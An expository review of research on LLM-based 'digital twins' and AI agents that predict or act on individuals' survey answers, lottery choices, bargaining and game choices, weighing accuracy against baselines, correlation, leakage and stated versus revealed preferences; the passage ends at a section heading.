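In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, the first version of their interview study, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with each participant for about two hours. The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, starting with a request for the person's life story, and improvised about 82 follow-up questions per person. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then received each transcript with an instruction to imitate the person. These twins matched 68.85% of participants' answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey. When participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched 81.25% of their own earlier answers. The study's well-known 85% figure is the twins' accuracy relative to that consistency.

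Twins that received only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71% on the same relative scale, so the interviews seemed to add 14 points. But the first version of the study didn't compare the twins with a majority baseline, which scored 75% in the revised 2026 version. Outsiders also couldn't judge how many of the survey answers were already in the interviews, because the transcripts are private.

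The twins that Toubia and colleagues built from survey answers in Twin-2K-500 scored slightly higher. With GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, they scored 71.72% on the held-out questions. Participants scored 81.72% when they answered the same questions again, so the twins' relative accuracy was about 88%. The test did not include a no-information or demographics-only baseline. The twins fell short of the 92.6% that Ahn and colleagues calculated for the average answer.

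The twins also did not always reproduce the results of the classic experiments among the held-out questions. In one, people estimate how many African countries belong to the United Nations after seeing a high or a low number, which usually pulls their estimates towards it. The twins showed no such effect because 98.8% of them gave the correct number, 54.

### The Columbia mega-study

Four of the six people who created Twin-2K-500 then joined a larger team, mostly at Columbia University, to test the twins on new questions. The team's 23 members designed 19 sub-studies in their own fields and preregistered them, recording their plans before collecting the data. The sub-studies had 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of the original participants took part in at least one sub-study.

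The researchers gave GPT-4.1, the larger model in the same family, each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions (about 128,000 characters of text) and had it answer the new questions as that person. They also tested it with only 14 demographic facts about each person and, separately, with no personal information.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Share of the full twins' gain over random | Correlation across people |
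|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0% | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 88% | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 98% | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 100% | 0.197 |

The full twins beat random answers by 0.119 (0.748 − 0.629). The model with no personal information beat random answers by 0.105, which is 88% of that gain. Adding demographics brings the share to 98%. The full twins beat the demographic twins by 0.002, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.37).

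The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. Its news release, which Scimex reproduces in *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, describes the twins as more like generic personas than like the people they represent. That description fits the accuracy column. The correlations are a little more favourable, since they more than double between the model given no information about the respondent and the full twins.

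### Why accuracy and correlation give different pictures

Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people who have similar demographics. When asked how much they feel a lack of control, one answers 2 out of 7 and the other answers 4. Twins given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while twins given full information might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, so both kinds of twins are equally accurate, but only the twins with full information put the two people in the right order.

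Something similar happened in one sub-study. For a question about lack of control, the correlation across people rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with full information, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

The typical correlation was much lower, which is another reason accuracy hardly changed. A correlation of 0.197 explains about 4% of the variation between people (0.197²), and one of 0.145 explains about 2%. The extra two percentage points barely reduce the size of a typical error. The model without personal information had a correlation of 0.080 only because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question and the model's answers varied with the version.

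Correlation across people better shows whether the 500 answers add knowledge of the individual, and it suggests that they add a little. Peng and colleagues compare the correlation of 0.197 to the one between people's height and intelligence. Noise in people's answers can't explain such a low correlation, at least if the new questions are about as noisy as the original held-out ones. On those original questions, Ahn and colleagues' estimate implies that people's earlier and later answers correlate at about 0.61, after subtracting each question's average.

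Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, including 0.78 for personality traits in their first version. But these are correlations across questions, which can be high without any knowledge of the individual.

In the revised interview study, twins that received only demographics reached a correlation of 0.73 on the five personality traits. But their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as the error from predicting the sample average for everyone.

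In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) calculated both kinds of correlation on the Twin-2K-500 data. The correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance. The correlations across questions were medium to large for the same models. The gap between Park's figures and those from Columbia is therefore weak evidence of whose twins are better.

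### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues found five systematic differences between the twins' answers and the human ones. The first, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins are too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant on 140. The full twins' answers were also closer to those of the model given no information about the person (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the person's own (0.252).

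Whether low variation is a fault depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants a simulated population needs the twins' answers to vary as much as people's do. For predicting individuals, Cronbach's formula implies that predictions that correlate 0.2 with the answers are most accurate when their standard deviation is a fifth of the answers' standard deviation. If the variance of people's answers is 1 and the predictions have the right average, the lowest possible mean squared error is 0.96. Predicting the average for everyone gives an error of 1, and spreading the predictions as widely as the real answers gives 1.6. Making the twins' answers more varied without improving their correlation with people's answers would therefore make individual predictions worse.

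The second distortion is stereotyping. The full twins' answers differed from the demographic twins' answers by only 0.132, less than they differed from the generic or human answers. Peng and colleagues conclude that the model relies heavily on demographics and neglects the rest of the data. That may well be right, but the distances exaggerate the problem. Both sets of twins come from the same model and share the same 14 facts, whereas human answers contain noise that no twin could predict. On the original held-out questions, a person's two answers to the same question differed by about 0.18 on average.

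Twins were also more accurate for participants with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues call this difference between groups representation bias. Some of it could come from how participants answer. On a rating scale, a prediction near the middle can't be far from a moderate person's answer. People also differ in how consistently they answer. In Park and colleagues' revised study, participants' own consistency over two weeks differed by 3.5 percentage points between education groups, while the accuracy of their best twins differed by 2.7 points.

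The fourth distortion concerns opinions. The twins answered more often than their human counterparts that people are fair and can be trusted, and that they themselves would pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. An interview study discussed later also found that models idealize people. The twins' answers also favoured technology, with more acceptance of hiring algorithms and less concern about targeted advertising. In Toubia and colleagues' first test, about 45% of participants supported more deportations, while 74.1% of the twins opposed them.

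Finally, the twins were too rational and too well informed. They answered questions with a correct answer almost perfectly, and they did not reproduce some common inconsistencies in how people choose between products. In a scenario from one of Toubia and colleagues' experiments, a flu kills 10% of the people who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins. An assistant with this bias would predict that nearly everyone accepts the vaccine and be wrong about almost half of them. Using more twins would not help, because nearly all of them make the same mistake.

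### Leakage from published surveys and experiments

The twins did behave irrationally in some famous experiments, which makes their rationality elsewhere harder to interpret. People tend to stay with a preselected option, a tendency called the default effect. The Columbia team found that the twins showed no default effect in a new experiment but a strong one in a classic experiment. This is probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment, and the twins gave the answers expected from the literature.

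A test made only of published experiments would not have shown this, and readers could have concluded that twins reproduce human irrationality when they only reproduce its textbook examples. Peng and colleagues therefore used new material in many sub-studies, and that material is a large part of why their test is more convincing than the one in Twin-2K-500.

This kind of leakage reveals what people typically do, which should help the no-information model about as much as the full twin. The difference between their scores is therefore safer evidence than either score alone, but comparing them doesn't protect against leakage of an individual's answers.

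Such leakage has become a possible problem for newer models. Toubia and colleagues put their participants' records online in 2025, and the Columbia team later released the answers to its new questions. A model trained after that could have had the answers it is asked to predict in its training data. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a good score from a recent model on these data would need a check, such as asking the model to complete a participant's record from a small part of it. Private data like Park and colleagues' transcripts carry much less of this risk, but outsiders can't easily verify results based on them.

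Interviews can also reveal survey answers, since a participant may mention a job, a church or a divorce that the survey then asks about. For their revised study, Park and colleagues compared all 54,694 possible pairs of survey and interview questions and removed 27 survey items that overlapped. Some answers remain because participants gave them in response to other interview questions. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews still state the answer to about one in ten of the remaining survey items, and give a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

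### Newer models and other ways of building twins

Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, a DeepSeek model, a version of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained to predict human behaviour. None clearly beat GPT-4.1, although GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are newer. The largest improvement came from removing the randomness in GPT-4.1's output, which raised the correlation from 0.197 to 0.232 and accuracy from 0.748 to 0.752.

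How researchers present the information also makes little difference. Toubia and colleagues compared a dozen combinations of models and methods, including summaries, step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning, and all scored between 67.9% and 71.9%. Peng and colleagues replaced the full record with a summary a tenth as long and got similar results.

Zhang and Ma reran the original Twin-2K-500 test with several openly available models. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, about the same as in 2025. There was more progress on the classic experiments. DeepSeek V4-Flash, one of the newest models tested, reproduced 11 of 16 effects, while the others reproduced between five and seven. This is encouraging for researchers who want to simulate experiments, but it doesn't show that a model can predict individuals. These are also the published experiments most likely to appear in the model's training data.

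The 500 answers may not contain much information about the new questions. Researchers can test this by training a conventional statistical model on other people's answers. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) takes this approach to Twin-2K-500 by linking each participant to demographic groups and to the answers they chose. Peng and colleagues used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. For each of 106 outcomes, they trained it on up to 650 participants who had answered the question, then used it to predict the other participants' answers.

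A twin's correlation was about the same as that of XGBoost trained on 180 people's answers to the new question, although the twin had seen nobody's answer to it. This is an advantage when no survey has asked the question. But XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29 even with 650 people to learn from, which suggests that a better language model would improve the correlation only modestly with this information. Personality scales and reasoning tests may have little to do with whether someone would share a certain article.

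The twins were only as accurate as XGBoost trained on about 75 people. Answers from 75 people are enough to estimate the average answer to a question fairly well, but not to learn much about how hundreds of traits affect people's answers. The twins may therefore be no more accurate here than predicting the average answer for everyone. Peng and colleagues don't report that comparison.

Zhang and Ma found that the relevance of information about a person matters more than the amount. They had models predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire from different parts of those people's records. A selection of answers closely related to personality worked nearly as well as the entire record, and sometimes better, while demographics alone did much worse. This fits the XGBoost result, and it means that how closely the evidence relates to the new question may matter more than how long the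 person spent answering.

Most people have never answered 500 survey questions, but many have written a lot online. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral a person's Facebook posts and had each model answer a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. All four models were fairly old by the time the study came out.

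Di Cursi and colleagues used two baselines. The population baseline draws each answer at random from the known distribution of people's scores. It is easy to beat because random draws have twice the squared error of always predicting the average (from Cronbach's formula, with r = 0 and s = S). The harder baseline is the same model without the person's posts. Neither adding the posts nor using longer samples of the person's writing consistently reduced the error.

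Average error can hide failures on unusual people, so the researchers also measured error separately for people with low, middling and high trait scores. The models did best on the middle group. For people at the extremes, their predictions often stayed near the centre of the scale, or were good at one end and bad at the other. For instance, a model that rates everyone as fairly outgoing will seem accurate for extraverts but will be wrong about shy people.

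In a further test, the models received the person's actual trait scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 could then produce fitting answers, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism, so much of its difficulty seems to be in working out someone's personality from their posts. Current models might do better, and Facebook posts are much less informative than a two-hour interview about someone's life.

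A twin that predicts individuals poorly could still reduce the cost of surveys. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) examines this use on the predictions released with Twin-2K-500, treating the twins' answers as forecasts to combine with human data. It is a standard statistical result that a simple linear adjustment, using predictions that have a correlation of r with the real answers, can reduce the variance of an estimated average by at most r². With a correlation of 0.2, the reduction is at best 4%, so a survey would need about 960 people to match the precision of one with 1,000.

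### The reply from Park and colleagues

In 2026, Park and colleagues revised their interview study, partly to test for the distortions found at Columbia. They replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic, and added the majority baseline. They also built twins from survey answers, with and without the interview. Three of the researchers cofounded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it. The team collected the data before the company existed but made the revisions afterwards.

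| Predictor of the General Social Survey answers | Exact match | Relative to the participants' consistency | Share of the gap between majority answer and consistency closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Participant, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

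These are good results even by the strict standard in the last column. The demographic twins barely improve on the most common answer, but the interview twins close half of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency. Most of this gain of ten percentage points can't come from answers that participants stated outright in their interviews. If they stated one answer in ten, and the most common answer would have been right on about 59% of those anyway, looking them up would add roughly four points at most.

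Most distortions were also smaller in the richer twins. Across eight measures, using the interview and surveys together closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between the demographic twins and the human data. For example, the spread of the answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human spread. The twins built from both sources agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a model given no information about the person 64% of the time. The demographic twins agreed with that model more often than with the person.

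Park and colleagues describe this as a reversal of what Peng and colleagues found, but the Columbia twins had answers to more than 500 questions. Showing that demographic twins are generic, and that rich information fixes this, doesn't explain why rich information helped so little at Columbia.

The questions are a more likely explanation for the difference than the newer model. The General Social Survey asks about people's work, religion, family and political attitudes, which people also talk about in an interview about their lives. Many of the Columbia questions were about materials the participants had never seen. The newer model is probably not the main reason, because the interviews had already added 14 points over demographics with GPT-4o in the first version, and Peng and colleagues got no benefit from switching to newer models.

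The survey twins had information even closer to the questions they were asked. In the revised study, Park and colleagues removed from a twin's information only the survey questions it was about to answer. A twin asked about confidence in Congress could still see how much confidence the person had in the Supreme Court. In the first version, they tested survey twins of 100 participants after removing every question in the same category. Those twins scored 76%, well below the interview twins, whereas the revised survey twins did as well as the interview twins. The change of model may explain some of this improvement, but access to similar questions probably does too.

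Neither interviews nor surveys helped the twins predict what participants did with money. The participants played five economic games with real payments, making decisions such as how much to share with a stranger. With choices on a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice in each game gave an error of 0.28, while the participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The twins' error was 0.27 with demographics alone, 0.28 with the interview, and 0.29 with the interview and surveys combined, and these differences could easily be chance. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values and how they see themselves without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. A smaller model they fine-tuned on participants' answers reduced the error to 0.24, but did so by predicting nearly the same choices for everyone.

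## AI agents choosing between lotteries for the people who instructed them

Interviews and surveys didn't help Park and colleagues' twins predict what people did with real money, but earlier decisions of the same kind might be better evidence. Ellis and Huang tested this with choices between lotteries, and compared it with the more usual method, in which users tell the assistant what they want. Economists call the preferences people show through their choices "revealed preferences" and the ones they describe "stated preferences".

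### The choices, the instructions and the payment

Ellis and Huang recruited American adults online in early 2026 and analysed results from 267 of them. Each participant first made 13 choices between two lotteries, such as $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices on their behalf. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices as they did so. After that, they decided whether the agent should work from their choices or from their instructions. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves.

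Two agents, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, predicted the new choices. The choice agent received only the participant's first 13 choices, and the prompt agent received only the written instructions.

Participants didn't know that the study would score the agents against their new choices. If they had known, someone who had written "always take the higher average payment" might have followed that rule just to make the agent look accurate. The test would then have measured how well people obey their own instructions. Keeping participants unaware doesn't remove this problem entirely, because writing a rule down may make people more likely to follow it anyway. But that would raise the prompt agent's score, so it can't explain why the prompt agent did worse.

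A computer determined each participant's payment by randomly drawing one of four sets of decisions about the 13 new pairs, then one decision from that set. The four sets were the participant's own, the choice agent's, the prompt agent's, and those of whichever agent the participant had picked. The participant received whatever the chosen lottery paid, so a careless choice or a vague instruction could cost them money. This gave participants a reason to take every step seriously, and it makes their own choices a more trustworthy answer key than a patient's answer about an imagined stroke, although most of the prizes were under $10.

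The first 13 choices affected the payment only through the agent. Participants knew that the agent would learn from these choices, and some may have chosen more consistently than usual to make their preferences clear to it.

### A pair of lotteries

One of the new pairs was a larger version of a pair the participants had already seen:

| | Safer lottery | Riskier lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair | 25% chance of $3.85, 75% chance of $1.90 | 50% chance of $4.70, 50% chance of $0.80 |
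| New pair | 25% chance of $38.50, 75% chance of $19 | 50% chance of $47, 50% chance of $8 |

In the new pair, the riskier lottery pays $27.50 on average and the safer one $23.88. Whether someone accepts the risk for the extra $3.62 depends on how much they dislike risk. Expected utility theory, the standard economic model of such choices, describes this with a formula. In the version that Ellis and Huang used, the value of a lottery to someone with risk aversion ρ (below 1) is, apart from a constant factor:

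value = Σ probability × amount^(1 − ρ)

When ρ = 0, only the average payment matters. As ρ rises, large prizes count for less, and the safer lottery becomes the better one at about ρ = 0.53.

Suppose a participant earlier took the certain $3 over the 80% chance of $4. According to the formula, their ρ is above about 0.22. This rules out people who barely mind risk, but the participant could still choose either lottery in the new pair. Their choice in the smaller version of that pair is much more informative, because multiplying every amount by ten doesn't change which lottery has the higher value. Someone who follows the formula without mistakes will therefore choose the same way again.

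This also means the choice agent had a near copy of the question in its evidence, which is a mild form of leakage. One easy question also reappeared at ten times the stakes, and most of the other easy and hard pairs were slightly altered versions of earlier ones. Real assistants get many near-repeats too, such as a weekly grocery order, so the test isn't unrealistic, but it shows little about how well past choices predict an unfamiliar kind of decision. A rule that copies the participant's answer to the most similar earlier pair would be a useful comparison.

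### How much the agents learned about each person

Each set of 13 questions included two easy ones, in which one lottery was clearly better, and five hard ones, in which the lotteries were close or difficult to compare. The other six, which Ellis and Huang call behavioural, tested for a well-known departure from expected utility theory.

| Predictor | All 13 questions | Easy (2) | Hard (5) | Behavioural (6) |
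|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Claude with no information about the person | 65% | – | – | – |
| Prompt agent | 71% | 95% | 66% | 66% |
| Choice agent | 74% | 99% | 69% | 70% |
| Expected utility formula, fitted to each person's earlier choices | 75% | 99% | 70% | 72% |

Without any information about the participant, Claude beat a coin flip by 15 points. The choice agent, which also had the participant's earlier choices, increased that margin by nine points to 24. Providing written instructions instead increased it by only six.

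The easy questions distort this comparison because nearly everyone answers them the same way. Ellis and Huang give the no-information score only for all 13 questions together, but one can estimate it for the other 11. The overall score of 65% is 8.45 correct answers out of 13. If Claude got 99% of the two easy questions right without personal information, they account for about 1.98 of those answers. That leaves 6.47 out of 11, or 59%, on the hard and behavioural questions. The choice agent scored about 70% on the same 11 questions. So on the questions where people disagree, Claude scored about nine points above chance without personal data, and the earlier choices added about 11 more.

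Some of those 11 points may not come from knowledge of the individual. When the choice agent was given only a participant's answers to the two easy questions, its overall score was 68%, three points above the no-information baseline. But those answers hardly distinguish one participant from another. If the three points aren't due to chance, the answers probably gave Claude information about the participants in general, such as that they were paying attention and preferred higher payments. A wrong-user control, in which the agent is given another participant's 13 choices, would show how much of the 11-point gain comes from such general information.

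A majority baseline, which always predicts the most common choice, would also help. Claude without personal information makes roughly the same predictions for everyone, so this baseline must score at least about 65% and could score much higher. Ellis and Huang don't report this baseline, and the expected utility formula can't replace it because they fitted the formula separately to each participant.

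The formula is still a useful check on the language model. It uses two numbers per person, one for risk aversion and one for how consistently the person picks the lottery with the higher value. It predicted the new choices about as well as Claude did (the one-point difference could easily be chance), and Claude and the formula made the same prediction 80% of the time. A more complicated formula, from a theory that allows for the behavioural departures, gave similar results. For predicting lottery choices, then, a language model has no advantage over a statistical model that takes almost no computation, though the formula can't read instructions or carry out tasks such as booking flights.

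These very different methods all stop at about 75%, possibly because the participants' own choices are inconsistent. Ellis and Huang never asked anyone the same question twice, so we don't know how well participants' earlier answers would predict their later ones. They took one easy and four hard questions from an experiment on how people answer repeated questions, described in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015). Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) report in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* that 71% of their participants gave different answers to the same question even when they knew it was being repeated several times in a row. This happened almost only on hard questions.

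That 71% is the share of people who ever changed an answer, so it can't be used as a ceiling on the agent's accuracy. If participants would repeat 99% of their easy choices and 75% of the others, they would give the same answer to 79% of all questions, and the choice agent's 74% would be close to that. If they would repeat 95% of the others, the figure would be 96%, and the agent would be well below it. Researchers would have to ask the same people again to find out which is closer to the truth.

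### Why the instructions did worse

The participants' instructions were not better evidence than their 13 choices, even though people know more about themselves than 13 choices can show. To find out why, Ellis and Huang had Claude write instructions for each participant from that person's 13 choices, under the same rules as the participants. An agent given only these instructions scored 73%, about the same as the choice agent and significantly better than the agent given the participants' own instructions. So text can hold most of the useful information, and the participants' instructions left some of it out.

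The participants' instructions were much shorter than Claude's, averaging 239 characters compared with 1,546. Participants used the words "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as they did. An instruction such as "pick the one with the highest chance of winning" gives no guidance on the $47 pair, because both lotteries always pay something.

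Ellis and Huang conclude that people have difficulty putting their preferences into words. But the participants may just not have tried very hard, since the task required only a minute and the stakes were low. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. It would help to pay some participants much more for good instructions, or to let them watch the agent make a few choices and then revise what they wrote.

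Writing good instructions is also not easy for every model. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it scored 71% with the instructions it wrote from people's choices, no better than with the participants' own. It scored 74% with Claude's instructions, so it is unlikely that Claude did well only because it was reading its own style of writing.

The wording of the instructions provides weaker evidence. Participants whose instructions resembled Claude's tended to have a smaller gap between their two agents, but the resemblance explained only about 1% of the variation in that gap.

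### People who break the rules of expected utility

Many people take $3 for certain over an 80% chance of $4, but then prefer a 20% chance of $4 to a 25% chance of $3. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Under expected utility theory, the first choice means that $3 is worth more to the person than 0.8 times the value of $4. Multiplying both sides by 0.25 should therefore leave the preference unchanged:

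value of $3 > 0.8 × value of $4

0.25 × value of $3 > 0.2 × value of $4

The French economist Maurice Allais described reversals like this in 1953. Each participant could show up to four of them, in either direction, in the behavioural questions. A quarter of participants showed none, 52% showed one or two, and 23% showed three or four.

People with more reversals were harder to predict, especially from their instructions. The regression by Ellis and Huang implies these scores:

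| Reversals in the first 13 choices | Prompt agent | Choice agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 78% |
| All four | 61% | 68% |

For the people with four reversals, the instructions seem to have been nearly useless, since 61% is below the 65% that Claude averaged with no information at all. (Claude without information may also do worse on these particular people, so the comparison is rough.)

Ellis and Huang suggest that people with many reversals have more complicated preferences, which are hard to describe but still affect their choices. For instance, someone might weigh certainty separately from risk without thinking of it as a rule. Another explanation is that these people were choosing partly at random. A participant who flipped a coin on every question would show two reversals on average, and no agent could predict their next choice.

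But randomness alone doesn't fit the results very well. The choice agent lost less accuracy than the prompt agent, even though random choices would also have made its evidence less reliable. With GPT-5.4, the choice agent's advantage grew even faster with the number of reversals. However, participants who chose carelessly may also have written careless instructions, which could produce the same pattern. Repeating questions would also help here, because people with stable but unusual preferences would show the same reversals again.

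An assistant may need only a few of a user's choices to do as well as it would with the user's written instructions. With two hard or two behavioural choices, though not with two easy ones, the choice agent did as well as the prompt agent did with the full instructions. Further choices helped less and less.

### Users picking the less accurate agent

The choice agent was more accurate for 46% of participants and the prompt agent for 28%, with ties for the rest. Ellis and Huang asked participants to pick one of the two agents before they made the new choices. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the agent that was more accurate for them, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Giving everyone the choice agent would have been right for about 62% of the same group (46 ÷ 74).

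Most people acted on their beliefs about which agent was better, but those beliefs were inaccurate. Ellis and Huang later paid them to guess how many questions each agent had predicted correctly, and 82% had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. People who picked the prompt agent thought it was more accurate, but on average it was less accurate for them. Those who picked the choice agent were right that it was better on average, but greatly overestimated the difference. When explaining their decision, 76% mentioned how capable the AI was, and only 49% mentioned how well they had communicated what they wanted.

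Still, the 56% figure may understate people's judgment. The agents differed by three points on average, which is less than half a question out of 13, so luck often decided which one did better. Suppose a user's two agents disagree on three questions, and the choice agent is right in 60% of such disagreements in the long run. It will be right on at least two of the three only 65% of the time, so a user who correctly judged it to be the better agent would be counted as mistaken more than a third of the time. To measure how well people judge their agents, researchers would need many more questions per person, or agents that differ more in quality.

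The mistakes in this experiment also cost participants little, partly because some pairs of lotteries had the same average payment. The same misjudgment would matter more if someone had to decide whether an assistant should manage their savings based on their trading history or on a paragraph about their goals.

### When choices and instructions conflict

An assistant would normally have both kinds of evidence, so Ellis and Huang gave an agent both and looked at the questions on which the choice agent and the prompt agent disagreed. On these questions, Claude followed the instructions more often than GPT-5.4 did. Ellis and Huang think this fits the companies' training methods, because Anthropic trains its models with written principles that give weight to a user's stated goals, whereas OpenAI relies on people's ratings of answers. This explanation is a guess, since the two models differ in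 many other ways.

Each question has only two answers, so whenever the agents disagree, exactly one is right. If they disagreed on a quarter of the questions, the three-point gap would mean that the agent using the choices was right on 56% of those questions and the agent using the instructions on 44%. A model that always followed the choices would therefore score slightly better, but it would still be wrong in nearly half of these conflicts and would be overruling the user's instructions.

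The answer key also favours the choices, because it consists of more choices of the same kind. Any habit or bias in the first 13 is likely to reappear in the next 13, and an agent that reproduces it gets credit. Suppose a traveller always books at the last minute, regrets the expense, and tells an assistant to book early from now on. If the answer key is what the traveller would have booked alone, the test would mark the assistant wrong for booking early.

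Ellis and Huang chose lotteries partly to avoid cases where stated and revealed preferences differ because people give in to temptation or say what sounds respectable. They acknowledge that it is unclear which preferences an agent should serve in those cases. Their result is therefore good evidence that a few choices predict the next similar choice better than a short instruction does, but much weaker evidence that assistants should trust behaviour over instructions in general.

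### Agents that bargain for their users

In *Agentic Interactions* by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), people wrote instructions for agents that bargained with each other as buyers and sellers. According to notes from a talk on *Agentic Interactions* (2025), the agents were trading cars, and the weaker instructions mostly set strict limits such as a maximum price, while the better ones were richer. The results varied at least as much as when people bargained directly, and they depended on who had written the instructions. Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025) quotes the researchers' term for skill at instructing agents, "machine fluency", and their warning that it could become a new source of inequality.

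This supports the view that people differ in how well they instruct agents. But an agent can get a good price without correctly predicting what its user would choose. A seller who wanted a quick, friendly deal might be unhappy with an agent that held out for more money.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods. The company gave 69 of its employees $100 each, and Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded without consulting them. In the market whose deals were binding, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

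Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some employees had a weaker model as their agent. The weaker agents got $2.68 less when selling the same item and paid $2.45 more when buying it. The employees didn't seem to notice. Among the 28 who had the stronger model in one of these markets and the weaker one in another, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or the chance of a sale once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices that sellers who gave those instructions had asked for.

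Unlike Ellis and Huang's study, Project Deal has no record of what participants would have chosen themselves. It relied on their satisfaction afterwards, and they were employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude. One of them received a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic describes this as an uncannily accurate model of his preferences. It did match the kind of snowboard he likes, but he probably would not have chosen to buy a second one.

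An agent that had to ask first would probably have avoided this purchase. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares three arrangements in negotiation games with 243 participants. Each participant played with an AI that proposed moves for them to accept or reject, one that commented on their own proposals, and one that decided alone. When the user has the final decision, they can take a moment to reject a wrong prediction before the agent buys a snowboard. The assistant would also have a record of what they accept and refuse, which is the kind of evidence that worked best in the lottery experiment.

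## Predicting choices from real users' histories

The lottery experiment suggested that a few past choices are good evidence about the next similar one. Shops, games and apps have a huge amount of this evidence because they record what their users click, buy and refuse. Benchmarks that use these records give a model someone's history up to a certain moment and the options they had next, and the model has to predict which one they chose.

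A survey twin works from answers to questions that researchers wrote to learn about a person, whereas a record of behaviour is a by-product of playing or shopping. The people in these records weren't trying to describe themselves, and the correct answer in each test is a choice they made for their own reasons. But researchers can't have a shopper repeat a purchase under the same conditions, so these tests usually have no test-retest ceiling. Researchers also have to decide which of the options a person didn't take to include in the test, and this can change the scores greatly.

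### Choices in interactive stories

In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026) describe six games they built at Microsoft Research from branching stories written by GPT-4o. At each branching point, the player picks what happens next, usually from four options. The players were 8,167 unpaid volunteers from a programme in which Xbox users try unreleased software, and they made 44,226 choices. The first 80% of each player's choices served as evidence for predicting the last 20%, which gave 8,293 test cases.

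| Predictor | What it uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | nothing | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | the text of the story and the options | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 without history | the text of the story and the options | 30.9% |
| SASRec | the order of the player's earlier choices | 34.1% |
| GPT-5 with history | the text and the player's earlier choices | 34.2% |
| Popularity | how often players chose each option | 36.4% |
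| Matrix factorization | which players chose which options | 37.7% |

The popularity baseline is the same as the majority baseline. SASRec is a neural network that recommends products by learning which of a person's earlier choices best predict the next one.

Matrix factorization starts from a large table with a row for every player and a column for every option. It gives each player and each option a short list of numbers, and adjusts them until multiplying the two lists together roughly reproduces the recorded choices:

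score = Σ (player's number × option's number)

Suppose each list has two numbers, and the first comes to reflect fighting and the second talking. For a player with 0.9 and 0.1, "draw your sword" (0.8 and 0.2) would score 0.74 and "offer a truce" (0.1 and 0.9) would score 0.18. The method identifies similar options by whether the same people choose them, without using the options' text.

Xu and colleagues conclude that language models may default to majority preferences instead of adapting to individuals. Their results don't really show this, because a model that always picked the majority's choice would have scored 36.4%, and GPT-5 scored less. The popularity baseline and matrix factorization both learned from other players' choices in these stories, while GPT-5 had to guess what people like from the text. GPT-5's score without the player's history is therefore the fairer comparison, and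 adding the history raised that score by 3.3 points. An interesting next test would be whether GPT-5 can improve on the vote counts when it is given them as well.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so newer models might do better. But the older GPT-4o scored 33.9% with users' histories, only 0.3 points lower than GPT-5.

Matrix factorization beat popularity by 1.3 points, or about 111 correct predictions. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of personal preferences. Matrix factorization did better among people who had played one story (38.4% to 35.2%), but popularity did better among those who had played at least two (37.8% to 36.8%), which is odd because these players had revealed more about themselves. Xu and colleagues suggest that active players may be exploring the stories instead of following their usual tastes.

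Because of how the stories branch, two first-time players who reach the same scene on the first day of a story must have made the same choices to get there, so their records in that story don't distinguish them. For people who have played only one story, matrix factorization may therefore be producing better estimates of what players in general choose rather than learning about the individual.

### The same story or another one

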